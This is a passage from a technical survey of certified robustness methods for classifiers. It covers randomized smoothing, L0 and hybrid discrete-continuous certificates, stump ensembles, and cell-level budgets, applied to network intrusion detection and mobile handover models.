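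Li tested the method on two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which read the features of a connection as text. The datasets were CIC-IDS-2018 (14 directly controlled features out of 25), HIKARI-2021 (25 of 82) and RT-IoT2022 (27 of 83). Models trained only on clean data did poorly under noise, with certified accuracy between 14% and 57% at radius 0.05 on the first two datasets. Li therefore added two noisy copies of each example to the training data, and four in a further experiment.

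The fairest comparison is with models trained and certified with noise on all features. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 0.05 with $\sigma = 0.25$.

| Dataset and model | Two copies, noise on $D$ | Two copies, noise on all | Four copies, noise on $D$ | Four copies, noise on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3 | 76% | 57% | 61% | 45% |
| CIC-IDS-2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 64% | 74% | 68% |
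| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82% | 99% | 88% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4% | 67% | 76% | 58% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 60% | 69% | 52% |

At radius 0.15, with two copies and noise on $D$, certified accuracy was 59% to 100% on the first two datasets. Li also calculates the radius that covers a change of 0.05 in every controlled feature at once, which is $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.19$ for CIC-IDS-2018 and about 0.25 for the other two datasets. At these radii, certified accuracy was 55% to 100% on the first two datasets and about 65% on RT-IoT2022 with four copies.

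Confining the noise to $D$ helps in most rows, but not reliably. Where noise on all features scores higher, as for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021, it is the better choice, because its certificate also covers changes to every feature, including those in $D$. Li also took the models trained with noise on all features and certified them with noise on random sets of features the same size as $D$. The average was 72%, against 70% for $D$ itself. The method mainly offers a guarantee about the right features rather than a higher score. The scores are rough, since Li trained each model once and certified at most 40 inputs per class.

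### Flags and numbered categories

Radii of 0.05 to 0.15 are too small to include a flipped flag, so in practice the certificate covers only changes to ports, counts and sizes. If an attacker flips even one flag, the certificate no longer guarantees the model's answer.

The noisy votes contain little evidence about flips either. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise pushes a given flag past its midpoint in only 2.3% of copies, and a model could misclassify all of those copies and still keep its majority.

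More noise may not solve this. On HIKARI-2021 with $\sigma = 1$, Li certified every test input for Qwen3, with a median radius of 1.83. That is larger than one flip if flags are coded 0 and 1, as Li describes them. But Li also reports preparing the data with a standard scaler, which divides each feature by its standard deviation. A flag's standard deviation is at most 0.5, so a flip would have size at least 2 after scaling, and about 10 for a flag set in 1% of connections. Li's 200 copies per input limit the radius to 1.83 even at the strongest noise, so if the scaler was applied to the flags, none of these certificates covers a flip.

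The integer-coded categories in RT-IoT2022 are no easier to handle. Li treats them like packet counts, for which one step is at most 0.0001 of the scale and rounding barely matters. But the certificate covers only changes between services with nearby codes, and no changes between protocols. If someone renumbered the services and retrained the model, a certificate with the same radius would protect against a different set of substitutions. The proof would still be valid, because rounding to the nearest code can be treated as part of the model, but it would not describe any particular attacker.

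The numbering also determines how much information the noise destroys. Noise of 0.25 is equivalent to about 16 steps in the list of 66 services, so a service in the middle of the list keeps its code in only about 2.5% of noisy copies. The first or last of the three protocols keeps its code in 84%. A smoothed model therefore gets a mostly correct protocol but almost no information about the service, only because the list of services is longer.

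One-hot encoding would remove the false order but bring back the problem of impossible inputs. Li excluded two well-known datasets because of it. In one of them, NSL-KDD, 48 features become 122 entries, and a budget defined on the features has no clear meaning for the entries.

### Changing traffic instead of features

Both repairs model the attacker as editing feature values directly. A real attacker sends packets, and software computes the features from them. One extra packet can raise the packet count and total bytes and also change the average size, duration and rate.

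Li's theorem requires every feature outside $D$ to stay exactly the same. Traffic rates are outside $D$, but they depend on packet counts, which are inside it. An attacker who changes a count may therefore also change a rate, which the certificate does not cover. Mobile-network features can depend on each other in the same way. For example, a handover success rate depends on the counters of handovers requested and completed, so a certificate based on noise in the counters alone would not cover a model that also uses the rate.

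Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, found a related gap in BARS. They altered the traffic itself, and most of it still escaped detection when tested against two detectors protected by BARS. Small changes to traffic can cause large changes in feature space, and these exceeded the certified bounds. The result is consistent with BARS's proof, which never covered changes that large, but it shows that a large average radius in feature space can mean little protection against the changes an attacker makes to traffic. Liu and colleagues suggest certifying changes to traffic directly, for instance by limiting the number of inserted packets.

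### Ignoring what the attacker can change

Another approach avoids measuring the attacker's changes by using a model that reads only information the attacker cannot affect, so its output cannot change under attack. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, bases a guarantee on this idea for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, here 95%.

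Let $O(x)$ be the set of all inputs that the attacker can produce from $x$, including $x$ itself. A representation $\phi$ is a reduced version of the input, and it is invariant if

$$\phi(x') = \phi(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in O(x).$$

If the model scores each label from $\phi(x)$ alone, every input in $O(x)$ receives the same scores and so the same set of labels. The 95% guarantee for normal traffic therefore also holds for attacked traffic, even if the attacker knows everything about the model. The same argument applies to a single predicted label, although Li's guarantee is for the set. The argument doesn't require adding noise or measuring distance, so it also works for flags and categories.

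Removing the features that the attacker sets directly is not enough, because other features depend on them. Li found the dependent features by randomly changing the attacker-controlled features of some sample connections, recomputing the rest by the dataset's rules, and discarding every feature that changed. On RT-IoT2022, five features remained: the duration of the connection and four measurements of the traffic coming back to the sender. Li then attacked three versions of the classifier with the most damaging of 20 random changes.

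| What the model reads | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| All features in the standard prompt | 99.4–99.6% | 5–12% |
| No directly controlled features | 94.2% | 93.2% |
| No controlled or dependent features | 85.7–92.2% | 85.7–92.2% |

The first and last rows cover three language models and the middle row only one. In the last version, all 180 attempted changes left the model's input identical, character for character. This version also lowered accuracy on normal traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points and enlarged the sets to an average of 1.10 to 1.44 labels, so some connections received more than one label and would have to go to a human analyst.

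The guarantee is only as exact as $O(x)$'s description of the attacker. Li acknowledges that a random search can miss a dependency. In addition, the rules for recomputing features apply to rows in a dataset, not packets in a network. A sender can make the connection last longer by pausing between packets, and extra packets may draw extra replies, yet duration and the number of returning packets are both among the five inputs that Li kept.

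A mobile-network model could use the same approach only if it can work without the inputs under attack. If the attacker can falsify only the reported load, a handover model could ignore load and still choose cells by signal strength, though it would sometimes send devices to full cells. If a compromised device can falsify its own RSRP reports, the model would have to ignore all of them, and it would have no information about which cells the device can receive.

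## Counting changed discrete features and budgeting continuous ones separately

A model that cannot do without the inputs under attack needs a guarantee that allows for some change in them. For bands, flags and other labels, the simplest way to limit that change is to count the altered features. The L0 distance between two inputs is this count:

$$\|x - \tilde{x}\|_0 = \#\{i : x_i \neq \tilde{x}_i\}.$$

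An L0 budget of $r$ lets the attacker change up to $r$ features, each to any other value it can take. In the seven-cell handover example, moving a cell to another band counts as one change however the engineer encodes the bands, and so does flipping its barring flag. The perturbation set contains no fractional bands or flags, because every feature takes one of its valid values.

### Random replacement instead of Gaussian noise

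*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) adapted randomized smoothing to this budget. In each noisy copy, a feature keeps its value with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes one of its $K$ other values with equal probability. The smoothed model returns the majority output, as before.

The proof again looks for the least favourable model that fits the one known fact, the probability $p$ of the leading output at the observed input $x$. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the altered input. Some noisy copies are more likely to come from $x$ than from $\tilde{x}$, and the likelihood ratio of a copy $z$ measures by how much:

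$$\frac{P(z \mid x)}{P(z \mid \tilde{x})}.$$

All copies with the same ratio form a region. In the worst case, the model returns the leading output on the copies with the highest ratios, since these contribute the most to $p$ relative to their probability after the attack. To find this case, one assigns the leading output to regions in descending order of ratio until their total probability under $x$ reaches $p$, including only part of the last region if necessary. The probability of the assigned part under $\tilde{x}$ is the lowest share the leading output can have after the attack, and the certificate holds if that share is above one half.

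When $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ differ only in one barring flag, which the noise flips with probability 0.1, the other features cancel out of the ratio and leave two regions.

| Value in the noisy copy | Probability from the original input | Probability from the altered input |
|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Flipped value | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first region uses up 0.9 of $p$ and contributes only 0.1 after the attack. Whatever remains of $p$ has to come from the second region, where it counts nine times over. The lowest share after the attack is therefore $0.1 + 9(p - 0.9)$, which exceeds one half when

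$$p > 0.9 + \frac{0.4}{9} \approx 0.944.$$

If the noise flips the flag with probability 0.2, the lowest share is $0.2 + 4(p - 0.8)$ and the requirement falls to $p > 0.8 + 0.3/4 = 0.875$. The same calculation for more flags gives these minimum values of $p$:

| Flags the attacker may flip | Noise flips each with probability 0.1 | Noise flips each with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 87.5% |
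| 2 | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 99.93% | 99.2% |

Gaussian noise can produce the same random flips if the model rounds each noisy flag to 0 or 1. With $\sigma \approx 0.59$, rounding flips a flag in 20% of copies, but the Gaussian radius covers one attacked flag only if $p$ is above 95.4%, compared with 87.5% for the discrete certificate. The Gaussian threshold is higher because its proof must also cover models that use the exact noisy value, which rounding removes. Lee and colleagues show that the discrete certificate is always at least as strong as the Gaussian one in this comparison.

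On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with every pixel turned black or white, the discrete proof certified an average of 3.46 changed pixels and the Gaussian proof 1.80 for the same smoothed network. A network trained for Gaussian noise reached 2.38. On ImageNet, where one change means replacing a single colour value of a pixel, certified accuracy against one change was 53.8% with random replacement and 37.2% with Gaussian noise. Against seven changes, it was 17.6% and 13.8%.

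Lee and colleagues also measured robustness exactly on MNIST by trying every possible change of one or two pixels. The smoothed network withstood all one-pixel changes on 95.4% of the images, and the certificate covered 92.1%. For two-pixel changes, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. The gap grows quickly with the number of changed pixels because the proof assumes a worst-case model that has little in common with a trained network.

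Random replacement suits features with few values. An RSRP code has 128 possible values, and if the noise keeps the true code in 80% of copies, a certificate against a change to one code requires $p > 99.9\%$. Replacing the code in 60% of copies would lower the requirement to just under 90%, but the model would then receive the true signal strength in only 40% of copies. That much noise protects against a jump of 100 dB, which is unnecessary if the operator is worried only about errors of 3 dB.

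### Different noise for zeros and ones

Barring flags are sparse, since most cells are not barred. Graphs are far sparser, and Bojchevski and colleagues set out to solve the problem this causes. In a citation network with 2,810 papers, flipping each possible link with a probability of 1% adds about 79,000 random links, or 28 per paper, compared with a real average of six.

The smoothing uses two probabilities, $p_+$ for turning a 0 into a 1 and $p_-$ for turning a 1 into a 0. The attacker has two budgets, $r_a$ for added ones and $r_d$ for deleted ones. With $p_+ = 0.01$ and $p_- = 0.6$, a graph neural network that classified the papers withstood an average of 9.99 deleted attributes or 3.38 added ones. With both probabilities set to 0.1, it withstood an average of 2.03 of either.

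Applied to the barring flag of the handover example, these two settings give a surprisingly good result. Suppose an attacker marks an open cell as barred. The noise clears that false mark in 60% of copies, so most copies of the altered input look like copies of the original. A copy with the flag at 0 has probability 0.99 before the attack and 0.6 after it, and the leading output survives if

$$p \times \frac{0.6}{0.99} > 0.5, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 0.825.$$

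The requirement is lower than with a 20% flip probability, even though the noise flips only 1% of the open flags. But the noise also clears 60% of the genuine bars, so the smoothed model would often treat a barred cell as open. The operator would then have to enforce barring with a fixed rule after the model's decision, and an attacker who could falsify the flag at that point would bypass the certificate.

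The method is also fast because it needs few regions. Features the attacker doesn't change cancel out of the likelihood ratio, as in the single-flag example. Among the altered features, each flip by the noise multiplies the ratio by the same factor, whether the attacker added or deleted the bit. The ratio therefore depends only on how many altered features the noise flips, from 0 to $r_a + r_d$, so there are $r_a + r_d + 1$ regions. For categorical features with a single replacement probability, there are $2r + 1$ regions, because each altered feature has its old value, its new value or some third value after the noise, and the ratio depends only on the difference between the numbers of old and new values.

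Neither count depends on the size of the input. Lee and colleagues' way of dividing the copies, by contrast, can produce up to $(d+1)^2$ regions for $d$ features. This is manageable for the handover model, whose 21 bands, flags and tilts would give at most 484 regions, but infeasible for a graph with millions of possible links.

### Verifying an L0 budget without noise

Verification can also handle an L0 budget, and it certifies the original model with no statistical error. But fast verifiers place linear bounds on each neuron and look for the extreme values of those bounds over a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members, and an L0 ball is not convex. For example, if one input has only its first feature altered and another only its second, the point halfway between them has both altered, which exceeds a budget of one feature.

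Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, worked out the smallest convex set that contains the ball. Let $\delta_i$ be the distance that feature $i$ has moved, as a share of the distance to the end of its range in that direction. For a budget of $t$ features, the set consists of all inputs within the permitted ranges that satisfy

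$$\sum_i \delta_i \le t.$$

A linear function has the same minimum over this set as over the original ball. That minimum is the function's value at the observed input minus the $t$ largest reductions that individual features could cause. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's example, a neuron computes $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$ from inputs between −1 and 1 and has the value 3.95 at the observed input. The three features could lower it by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. With a budget of two, the lower bound is $3.95 - 3 - 11.55 = -10.6$, compared with −12 if all three features can change. This small improvement made it possible to prove the required property at the network's output.

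On image classifiers, the new bounds alone were rarely enough. Against a change to a single pixel, they verified 94 of 97 robust images for one MNIST network, between 0 and 57 for four others, and none on two harder datasets. They were more useful inside CoVerD, an exact verifier that splits the task into many small sets of pixels. They made its hardest cases 1.2 to 7.1 times faster, though those cases could still take hours per image on eight graphics processors.

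A one-hot band can count as one feature with four channels, but the method lets each channel range freely between 0 and 1, so the set again includes inputs with two bands at once. For a handover model this small, an operator could use a simpler exact check and run the model on every possible single discrete change and every possible pair. Each cell has three other bands, one other flag value and ten other tilt steps, which makes $7 \times 14 = 98$ single changes and 4,417 pairs. RSRP and load are harder to handle because small errors in them can accompany any of these changes.

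### A joint certificate for both kinds of change

A joint budget $(d, \varepsilon)$ allows both up to $d$ discrete changes and a continuous change of L2 size up to $\varepsilon$. Delattre and colleagues derive a certificate for this budget by randomly replacing values in the discrete part $x_1$ and independently adding Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to the continuous part $x_2$.

In words, the theorem applies the earlier worst-case argument to both parts at once. For a particular discrete change from $x_1$ to $\tilde{x}_1$, let

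$$\gamma(z_1) = \frac{P(z_1 \mid \tilde{x}_1)}{P(z_1 \mid x_1)}$$

be the likelihood ratio of the noisy discrete part, this time with the altered input on top. The least favourable model gives the leading output to every copy whose combined ratio, discrete times Gaussian, lies below some threshold. In a slightly rearranged form of the theorem, a single number $s$ represents that threshold. It is the solution of

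$$\sum_{z_1} P(z_1 \mid x_1)\, \Phi\!\left(s - \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\gamma(z_1)\right) = p,$$

and the lowest share after the attack is

$$V = \sum_{z_1} P(z_1 \mid \tilde{x}_1)\, \Phi\!\left(s - \frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\log\gamma(z_1) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

The output is safe if $V$ exceeds one half for every discrete change within the budget. Smaller continuous changes need no separate check, because $V$ never rises as $\varepsilon$ grows. The Gaussian noise also simplifies the calculation. With discrete noise alone, the ratios jump from one value to the next, so the last region may be only partly filled. Adding Gaussian noise fills the gaps between the ratios, so there is exactly one solution for $s$.

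It is tempting to compute a discrete and a continuous certificate separately and promise both budgets at once. Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample. A discrete feature takes the value $a$ or $b$, and $b$ has a much larger likelihood ratio than $a$. The continuous part is a single number with Gaussian noise. The least favourable model accepts a copy when the logarithm of the discrete ratio plus a multiple of the continuous value stays below a threshold. The cut-off for the continuous value is therefore lower when the discrete value is $b$, and no pair of separate cut-offs, one for each part, describes such a rule. (They set the two ratios to 1 and a large $M$, which cannot both hold for probabilities that add up to 1, but the argument only needs the ratios to differ.)

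For example, suppose the noise in the handover model flips a barring flag in 20% of copies and shifts RSRP with $\sigma = 4$ dB, and the model outputs "stay" for 90% of the copies.

| Attacker's change | Lowest possible share for "stay" |
|---|---|
| Flip the flag | 60% |
| Shift one RSRP by 4 dB | 61% |
| Both | 32% |

Each change has a valid certificate, but the two together can overturn the decision. This happens with a model that outputs "stay" for copies with the original flag value as long as the noise shifts the signal by no more than 11 dB in the attacker's direction, which covers almost every such copy. For copies with the flag flipped, the model outputs "stay" only if the noise shifts the signal by less than 0.1 dB in that direction. Either attack alone leaves enough copies classified as "stay" to preserve the decision.

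To check that the method works on tables with both categorical and numerical features, Delattre and colleagues tested the theorem on US census data, using a linear classifier that predicts income. With no categorical changes, certified accuracy stayed above 30% up to an L2 radius of 1.9, where one unit is one standard deviation of a numerical feature. With two changes, they could certify nothing beyond a radius of 0.75. The results for one change fall in between. A certified accuracy of 30% is not yet useful protection, because a model that always gave the more common of the two answers would score at least 50% at any radius.

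The main experiment tests a filter for harmful combinations of text and images. Adding protection against one appended word fragment reduced the average certified image radius only from 3.99 to 3.76. Replacing existing fragments is closer to changing a category, and the average number of certified replacements fell from 1.02 with text noise alone to 0.33 with both text and image noise. These figures depend on an unusual decision rule, under which the filter reports "unsafe" if about 0.005% of the noisy copies are classified as unsafe. A handover model that decides by majority would have much smaller certified margins.

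An older joint defence, *MMCert* (2024), limits the number of altered elements in each type of input, such as a camera image and a depth image. It has no budget for small continuous changes, so a 1 dB error in all seven RSRP values would count as seven alterations. When Delattre and colleagues applied a defence of this kind to their text-and-image data, it certified no examples.

### Stump ensembles and traffic classifiers

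A restricted type of model can avoid random noise on categories. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) certifies models built from decision stumps, each of which compares one feature with a threshold and returns one of two scores. The ensemble averages these scores to choose between two classes.

Each stump reads only one feature, so all the stumps that read the same feature combine into a single step function. Independent noise on the numerical features makes the outputs of these functions independent, so an algorithm can add them up one feature at a time to get the exact distribution of the stumps' average output. The algorithm doesn't sample noisy copies of the input, so the certificate has no statistical error and isn't limited by the number of copies.

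The method adds no noise to categorical features. For each one, it finds the value that would push the average furthest towards the wrong class. It then sums the largest of these effects, up to the number of changes the budget allows, and shifts the whole distribution by that total. This accounts for discrete and continuous changes together because their effects add up in such a model.

On the same census data, which here had eight categorical features, Horváth and colleagues report the following certified accuracy, averaged over the two classes so that both count equally:

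| Categories changed | L2 radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 34.3% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 21.5% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 10.3% | 5.7% |

With two changed categories, the stump ensemble still has some certified accuracy at radius 1.5, while the hybrid method had none beyond 0.75. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different models and scoring methods. Always giving the same answer would score 50% here, and with one changed category the ensemble beats that only up to a radius of about 0.5. On a credit dataset, the ensemble scored 52.7% with one changed category and no numerical change.

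Using the categorical features was still worth the risk. At radius 0.75, a version without them fell to 27.4%, while the full model had 29.3% even after an attacker had changed two categories. The drawback is that in a stump ensemble, the effect of one feature on the score cannot depend on the value of another, so the model cannot learn to prefer a neighbour on the same band as the serving cell. Deeper trees could learn such a rule, but the method does not extend to arbitrary ensembles of them.

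The third joint design, *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), certifies network-traffic classifiers against an attacker who pads packets, delays them and inserts dummy packets. Padding and delays increase existing values, while an inserted packet changes the sequence, and the smoothing noise imitates both kinds of change. The certificate therefore matches what a sender can do more closely than a bound on computed features would. An inserted packet uses only one unit of the budget, however many computed features it alters.

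Yan and colleagues evaluated CertTA on two datasets with six traffic models, which read flow statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes. Against three attacks that combine both kinds of change, they report much stronger guarantees than BARS and two other certification methods, with very little loss on normal traffic. They also paired the certified models with anomaly detectors, so that the certificate covers small changes and the detectors are more likely to catch large ones. Delattre and colleagues describe CertTA's proof as an ad hoc construction for traffic. A handover model would need a new proof because its attacker alters reports and settings instead of packets.

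### A joint budget for seven cells

For the handover model, an operator might choose a joint budget of one discrete change anywhere and a small error in RSRP. Suppose that the noise keeps each band, flag and tilt in 80% of copies and otherwise picks another value at random, that RSRP has noise of 4 dB, and that load stays fixed. The hybrid theorem then gives the share of copies the leading output must win:

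| RSRP error | No discrete change | One flag | One band | One tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 87.5% | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| 4 dB in one cell | 84.1% | 95.1% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| 3 dB in all seven cells | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

A guarantee against any single discrete change has to meet the figure in the last column, which is difficult with such noisy input. The noise replaces about four of the 21 discrete features in a typical copy, and fewer than 1% of copies have all of them intact. The model must give the same output on nearly all of these copies before the certificate can cover one deliberate change. It might do so for easy decisions, such as those for a device close to its serving cell, but probably not for a device at the border between two cells.

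Because there are few discrete alternatives, the operator could also use a method similar to the one for stumps, adding noise to RSRP only and running the Gaussian certificate at the original input and at each of the 98 inputs with one discrete change. For an error of 4 dB in one cell, the model would have to return the same output on at least 84.1% of noisy copies at all 99 inputs, with every band, flag and tilt free of noise. This test is much easier to pass, but at 100,000 copies per input, one decision takes 9.9 million model runs, or about 450 million if two discrete changes are allowed.

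### When one step of tilt costs as much as a new band

The main objection to counting changes is that it treats them all alike. Tilting an antenna by one step is routine and has a small effect, while moving a cell to another band is a major reconfiguration, yet each counts as one change. In the table above, a tilt change even requires more votes than a band change. This is because tilt has eleven possible values and band has four, not because of their radio effects. Random replacement spreads its probability over more values for tilt, so a noisy copy of the original input is less likely to show the particular value the attacker chose.

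Limiting only the number of changed features also allows changes that are illegal or unlikely. For example, the attacker could move a cell to a band for which the site has no antenna, or tilt an antenna from one end of its range to the other in a single report. A model may therefore fail certification because of an input that could never occur.

The hybrid theorem partly addresses this objection. It computes $V$ for one discrete change at a time and then takes the minimum, so an operator can supply a list of allowed changes instead of including everything within $d$. The list might contain tilt changes of one step and moves between bands installed at the site. *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* describes a tool that searches for attacks on traffic classifiers and uses a constraint solver to keep only inputs that could really occur. The tool cannot prove that no attacks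 exist, but a solver with the same kind of rules could produce the legal alternatives for a certificate.

The noise can also reflect the order of the values while keeping tilt discrete, as long as every noisy value that is possible after the attack is also possible before it. Suppose the probability of a noisy tilt halves with each step away from the true one. Away from the ends of the scale, certifying against a one-step change then requires only about 75% of the votes, and a two-step change requires 87.5%. With uniform replacement, both required 98.8%.

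Another remedy is to set separate budgets. Bojchevski and colleagues distinguish additions from deletions, and they show how to give groups of features their own noise and limits, such as at most two tilt changes and one band change. The total number of regions is the product of the numbers for each group, so two groups need little computation, but the amount grows quickly as the operator adds more.

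None of these replies accounts for how likely a change is. A certificate covers the worst case in its set of allowed changes, so an operator can reflect likelihood only by excluding rare changes from the set, and an attacker may choose exactly those changes.

A joint budget also does not link the discrete changes to the continuous ones. When a cell moves to another band, its signal strength at the device also changes, perhaps by much more than the 3 or 4 dB that the continuous budget allows. The perturbation set then includes the unlikely combination of the new band with the old signal strength, and omits the new band with its true signal strength. Raising the continuous budget enough to include the real change would also allow equally large shifts in the other six cells.

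The mismatch is greatest when one cell's whole record is false. Rewriting its band, flag and tilt takes three discrete changes, and its RSRP and load may move across their full range. With a budget large enough to cover these changes, the attacker could also bar the three best neighbours and distort every cell's signal.

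## Limiting how many cells an attacker can alter

An operator who worries that one cell's whole record may be false can count altered cells instead of altered features. Write the input of the seven-cell handover model as seven records, $X = (x_1, \dots, x_7)$, one for each cell. A cell budget of $r$ covers every input $\tilde{X}$ with

$$\#\{i : \tilde{x}_i \neq x_i\} \le r.$$

The attacker may change any or all of an altered cell's band, barring flag, tilt, RSRP and load by any amount, but cannot change the other cells' records. As with an L0 budget, the coding of the features makes no difference.

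*Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) gives some reason to expect a small $r$. It notes that manipulating the raw data that cells send is much harder than attacking over the air, because the attacker has to compromise the cell itself. But one base station often runs three cells, so an attacker who takes it over may alter three records at once. A false report from a single phone can alter all seven records, because a phone reports the RSRP of every cell it can detect.

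A brief search found no published certificate with a cell budget for a mobile-network model. The nearest result is in Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies a monitor that watches a learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one when cell loads approach an unsafe level. The attacker may falsify up to $q$ measurement channels with any values, and the theorem gives conditions under which the monitor can still determine whether the network is safe. This protects the monitor's estimate, but the learned controller's output may still change. The methods below therefore come from work on images, video and graphs, and all the calculations for seven cells are invented illustrations.

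### A vote over every pair of cells

Suppose a model uses the seven records to judge whether the area is congested. It reads them two at a time, once for each of the 21 possible pairs, and takes the majority answer.

Each cell belongs to six pairs, so an attacker who rewrites one cell controls at most six votes. Each vote that switches from the leader to the rival cuts the lead by two, so the lead can shrink by at most 12. A result of 17 to 4 is therefore safe, because the attacker can reduce it only to 11 to 10, but a result of 16 to 5 could become 10 to 11.

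If two cells are altered, 11 of the 21 pairs contain at least one of them. Changing those 11 votes can turn even a unanimous vote into 10 to 11, so no lead is large enough to certify the prediction.

This certificate needs only 21 model runs and has no statistical error. Changing the number of cells in each vote gives the following requirements:

| Cells per vote | Number of votes | Votes one cell can affect | Votes needed against one altered cell | Votes needed against two |
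|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 21 | 6 | 17 | impossible |
| 3 | 35 | 15 | 33 | impossible |
| 4 | 35 | 20 | impossible | impossible |

Smaller groups give stronger guarantees, but each vote is then based on less information. For example, a model that takes only one cell as input cannot compare cells.

*MMCert* uses the same idea for inputs with far too many combinations to list. It draws a fixed number of elements at random from each type of input, such as video frames and pieces of sound, discards the rest and takes a majority vote over many such samples. With one type of input, $n$ elements, $k$ of them kept and $r$ altered, its condition is, apart from a small rounding correction,

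$$p_A - p_B \ge 2\left(1 - \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the two leading answers. The fraction is the chance that a sample misses every altered element. For $n = 7$, $k = 2$ and $r = 1$, the right-hand side is $12/21$, which is the margin of 12 votes in the example. (A lead of exactly 12 could end in a tie, but 21 votes for two answers cannot produce one.)

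The theorem also covers added and deleted elements, which is useful because the number of cells in a report varies. If an attacker adds a fake eighth cell, seven new pairs vote and the existing votes don't change, so 15 to 6 is enough. If a cell is deleted, six votes are lost, and 14 to 7 is enough. In the experiments with *MMCert*, certified accuracy was likewise lowest for alterations and highest for deletions. For emotion recognition from video and sound, it fell to zero with ten elements of each type altered, but stayed above 40% with ten added and above 60% with ten deleted.

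This method suits video much better than cells. The emotion model keeps five of 108 frames, and if eight frames are altered, the sample includes none of them about two thirds of the time. The frames also show much the same face, so five are often enough to identify the emotion. If two of seven cells are altered, a random pair includes neither of them less than half the time, and no cell can fully replace another.

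### Decisions that depend on one particular cell

The congestion example works because every cell provides some evidence about the area. But if the task is to choose a handover target and the best one is cell 3, only six of the 21 pairs include it. The other 15 provide no basis for a vote for cell 3, so it cannot win a majority even without an attacker.

An attacker with a budget of one cell can mark cell 3 as barred and set its signal to the minimum. A good handover model should choose another cell when it receives that record, so even with a better voting scheme, it should fail any certificate that requires its answer to stay the same.

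The operator could exclude the serving cell and the chosen target from the budget and certify only against changes to the remaining five cells. This is reasonable if the attacker is likely to control some other cell, but it leaves out an attacker who controls the serving cell or the target and so has the most direct influence on the decision.

A model can also limit the damage if it scores each cell using only that cell's own record and picks the highest score. An attacker who rewrites one cell's record can then draw the device to that cell or, if it already had the highest score, send the device to the runner-up. The attacker cannot change the order of the other six cells. This holds for any such scoring function and needs no noise or voting, but the model can no longer compare cells' records when scoring them.

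### Adding noise to a random selection of cells

Removing a cell discards everything it reported. Hierarchical smoothing, the method of Scholten and colleagues, can keep some of that information. It treats the input as a matrix with one row per entity. For each noisy copy, it selects each row independently with probability $q$, adds noise only to the selected rows, and attaches a marker to every row showing whether it was selected.

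The attacker may alter up to $r$ rows, with a total change of L2 size at most $\varepsilon$. If a copy leaves an altered row free of noise, the true row appears there before the attack and the false one after it, so the two cases have no such copy in common. Copies of this kind have probability

$$\Delta = 1 - q^r.$$

The proof assumes the worst about them: all gave the leading output before the attack and none does afterwards. In the remaining copies, every altered row carries noise, and the ordinary smoothing proof applies to those rows alone. If the leading output has probability $p$, Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ gives a certificate for

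$$\varepsilon < \sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p-\Delta}{1-\Delta}\right) - \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\Delta)}\right)\right].$$

With $q = 1$, every row receives noise, $\Delta$ is zero and the formula becomes Cohen and colleagues' radius.

If each row holds one cell's record, this limits both how many cells an attacker can alter and how much the attacker can change within them. Suppose an attacker can shift one cell's RSRP by up to 20 dB, and the noise strength is also 20 dB.

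| Chance that a cell receives noise | Average number of cells without noise | Share of copies the leading output must win |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 84.1% |
| 85% | 1.1 | 90.6% |
| 70% | 2.1 | 95.9% |
| 60% | 2.8 | 98.5% |

Leaving more cells untouched gives the model better data but raises the share it has to win. The formula alone does not show which effect is larger.

In experiments by Scholten and colleagues, hierarchical smoothing offered better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness than adding noise to the whole input or removing rows completely, particularly when the attacker changed few rows by a large amount. They tested a wide range of settings on small photographs with up to three altered pixels, and on a citation network in which the attacker could delete up to 40 attributes of one paper. Noise on the whole input kept accuracy high but certified less, while removing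 rows did the reverse. Good settings for hierarchical smoothing selected most rows, 81% in the citation network and 85% in the photographs.

The theorem accepts any inner noise that acts independently on each entry, not only Gaussian noise. One could therefore randomly replace a cell's band, flag and tilt while adding Gaussian noise to its RSRP and load. The altered cell would then have its own joint budget, such as one discrete change and a 20 dB shift in RSRP. Scholten and colleagues do not test such a mixture.

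When each selected row is replaced with a blank, the guarantee depends only on how many cells an attacker alters, not on how much each one changes. The condition is then $p - \Delta > 1/2$. If the method blanks each cell with probability 72%, a guarantee against one arbitrarily altered cell requires more than 78% of the copies to give the same prediction. An operator can compute the share that agrees exactly, because seven cells allow only $2^7 = 128$ patterns of blank and visible records.

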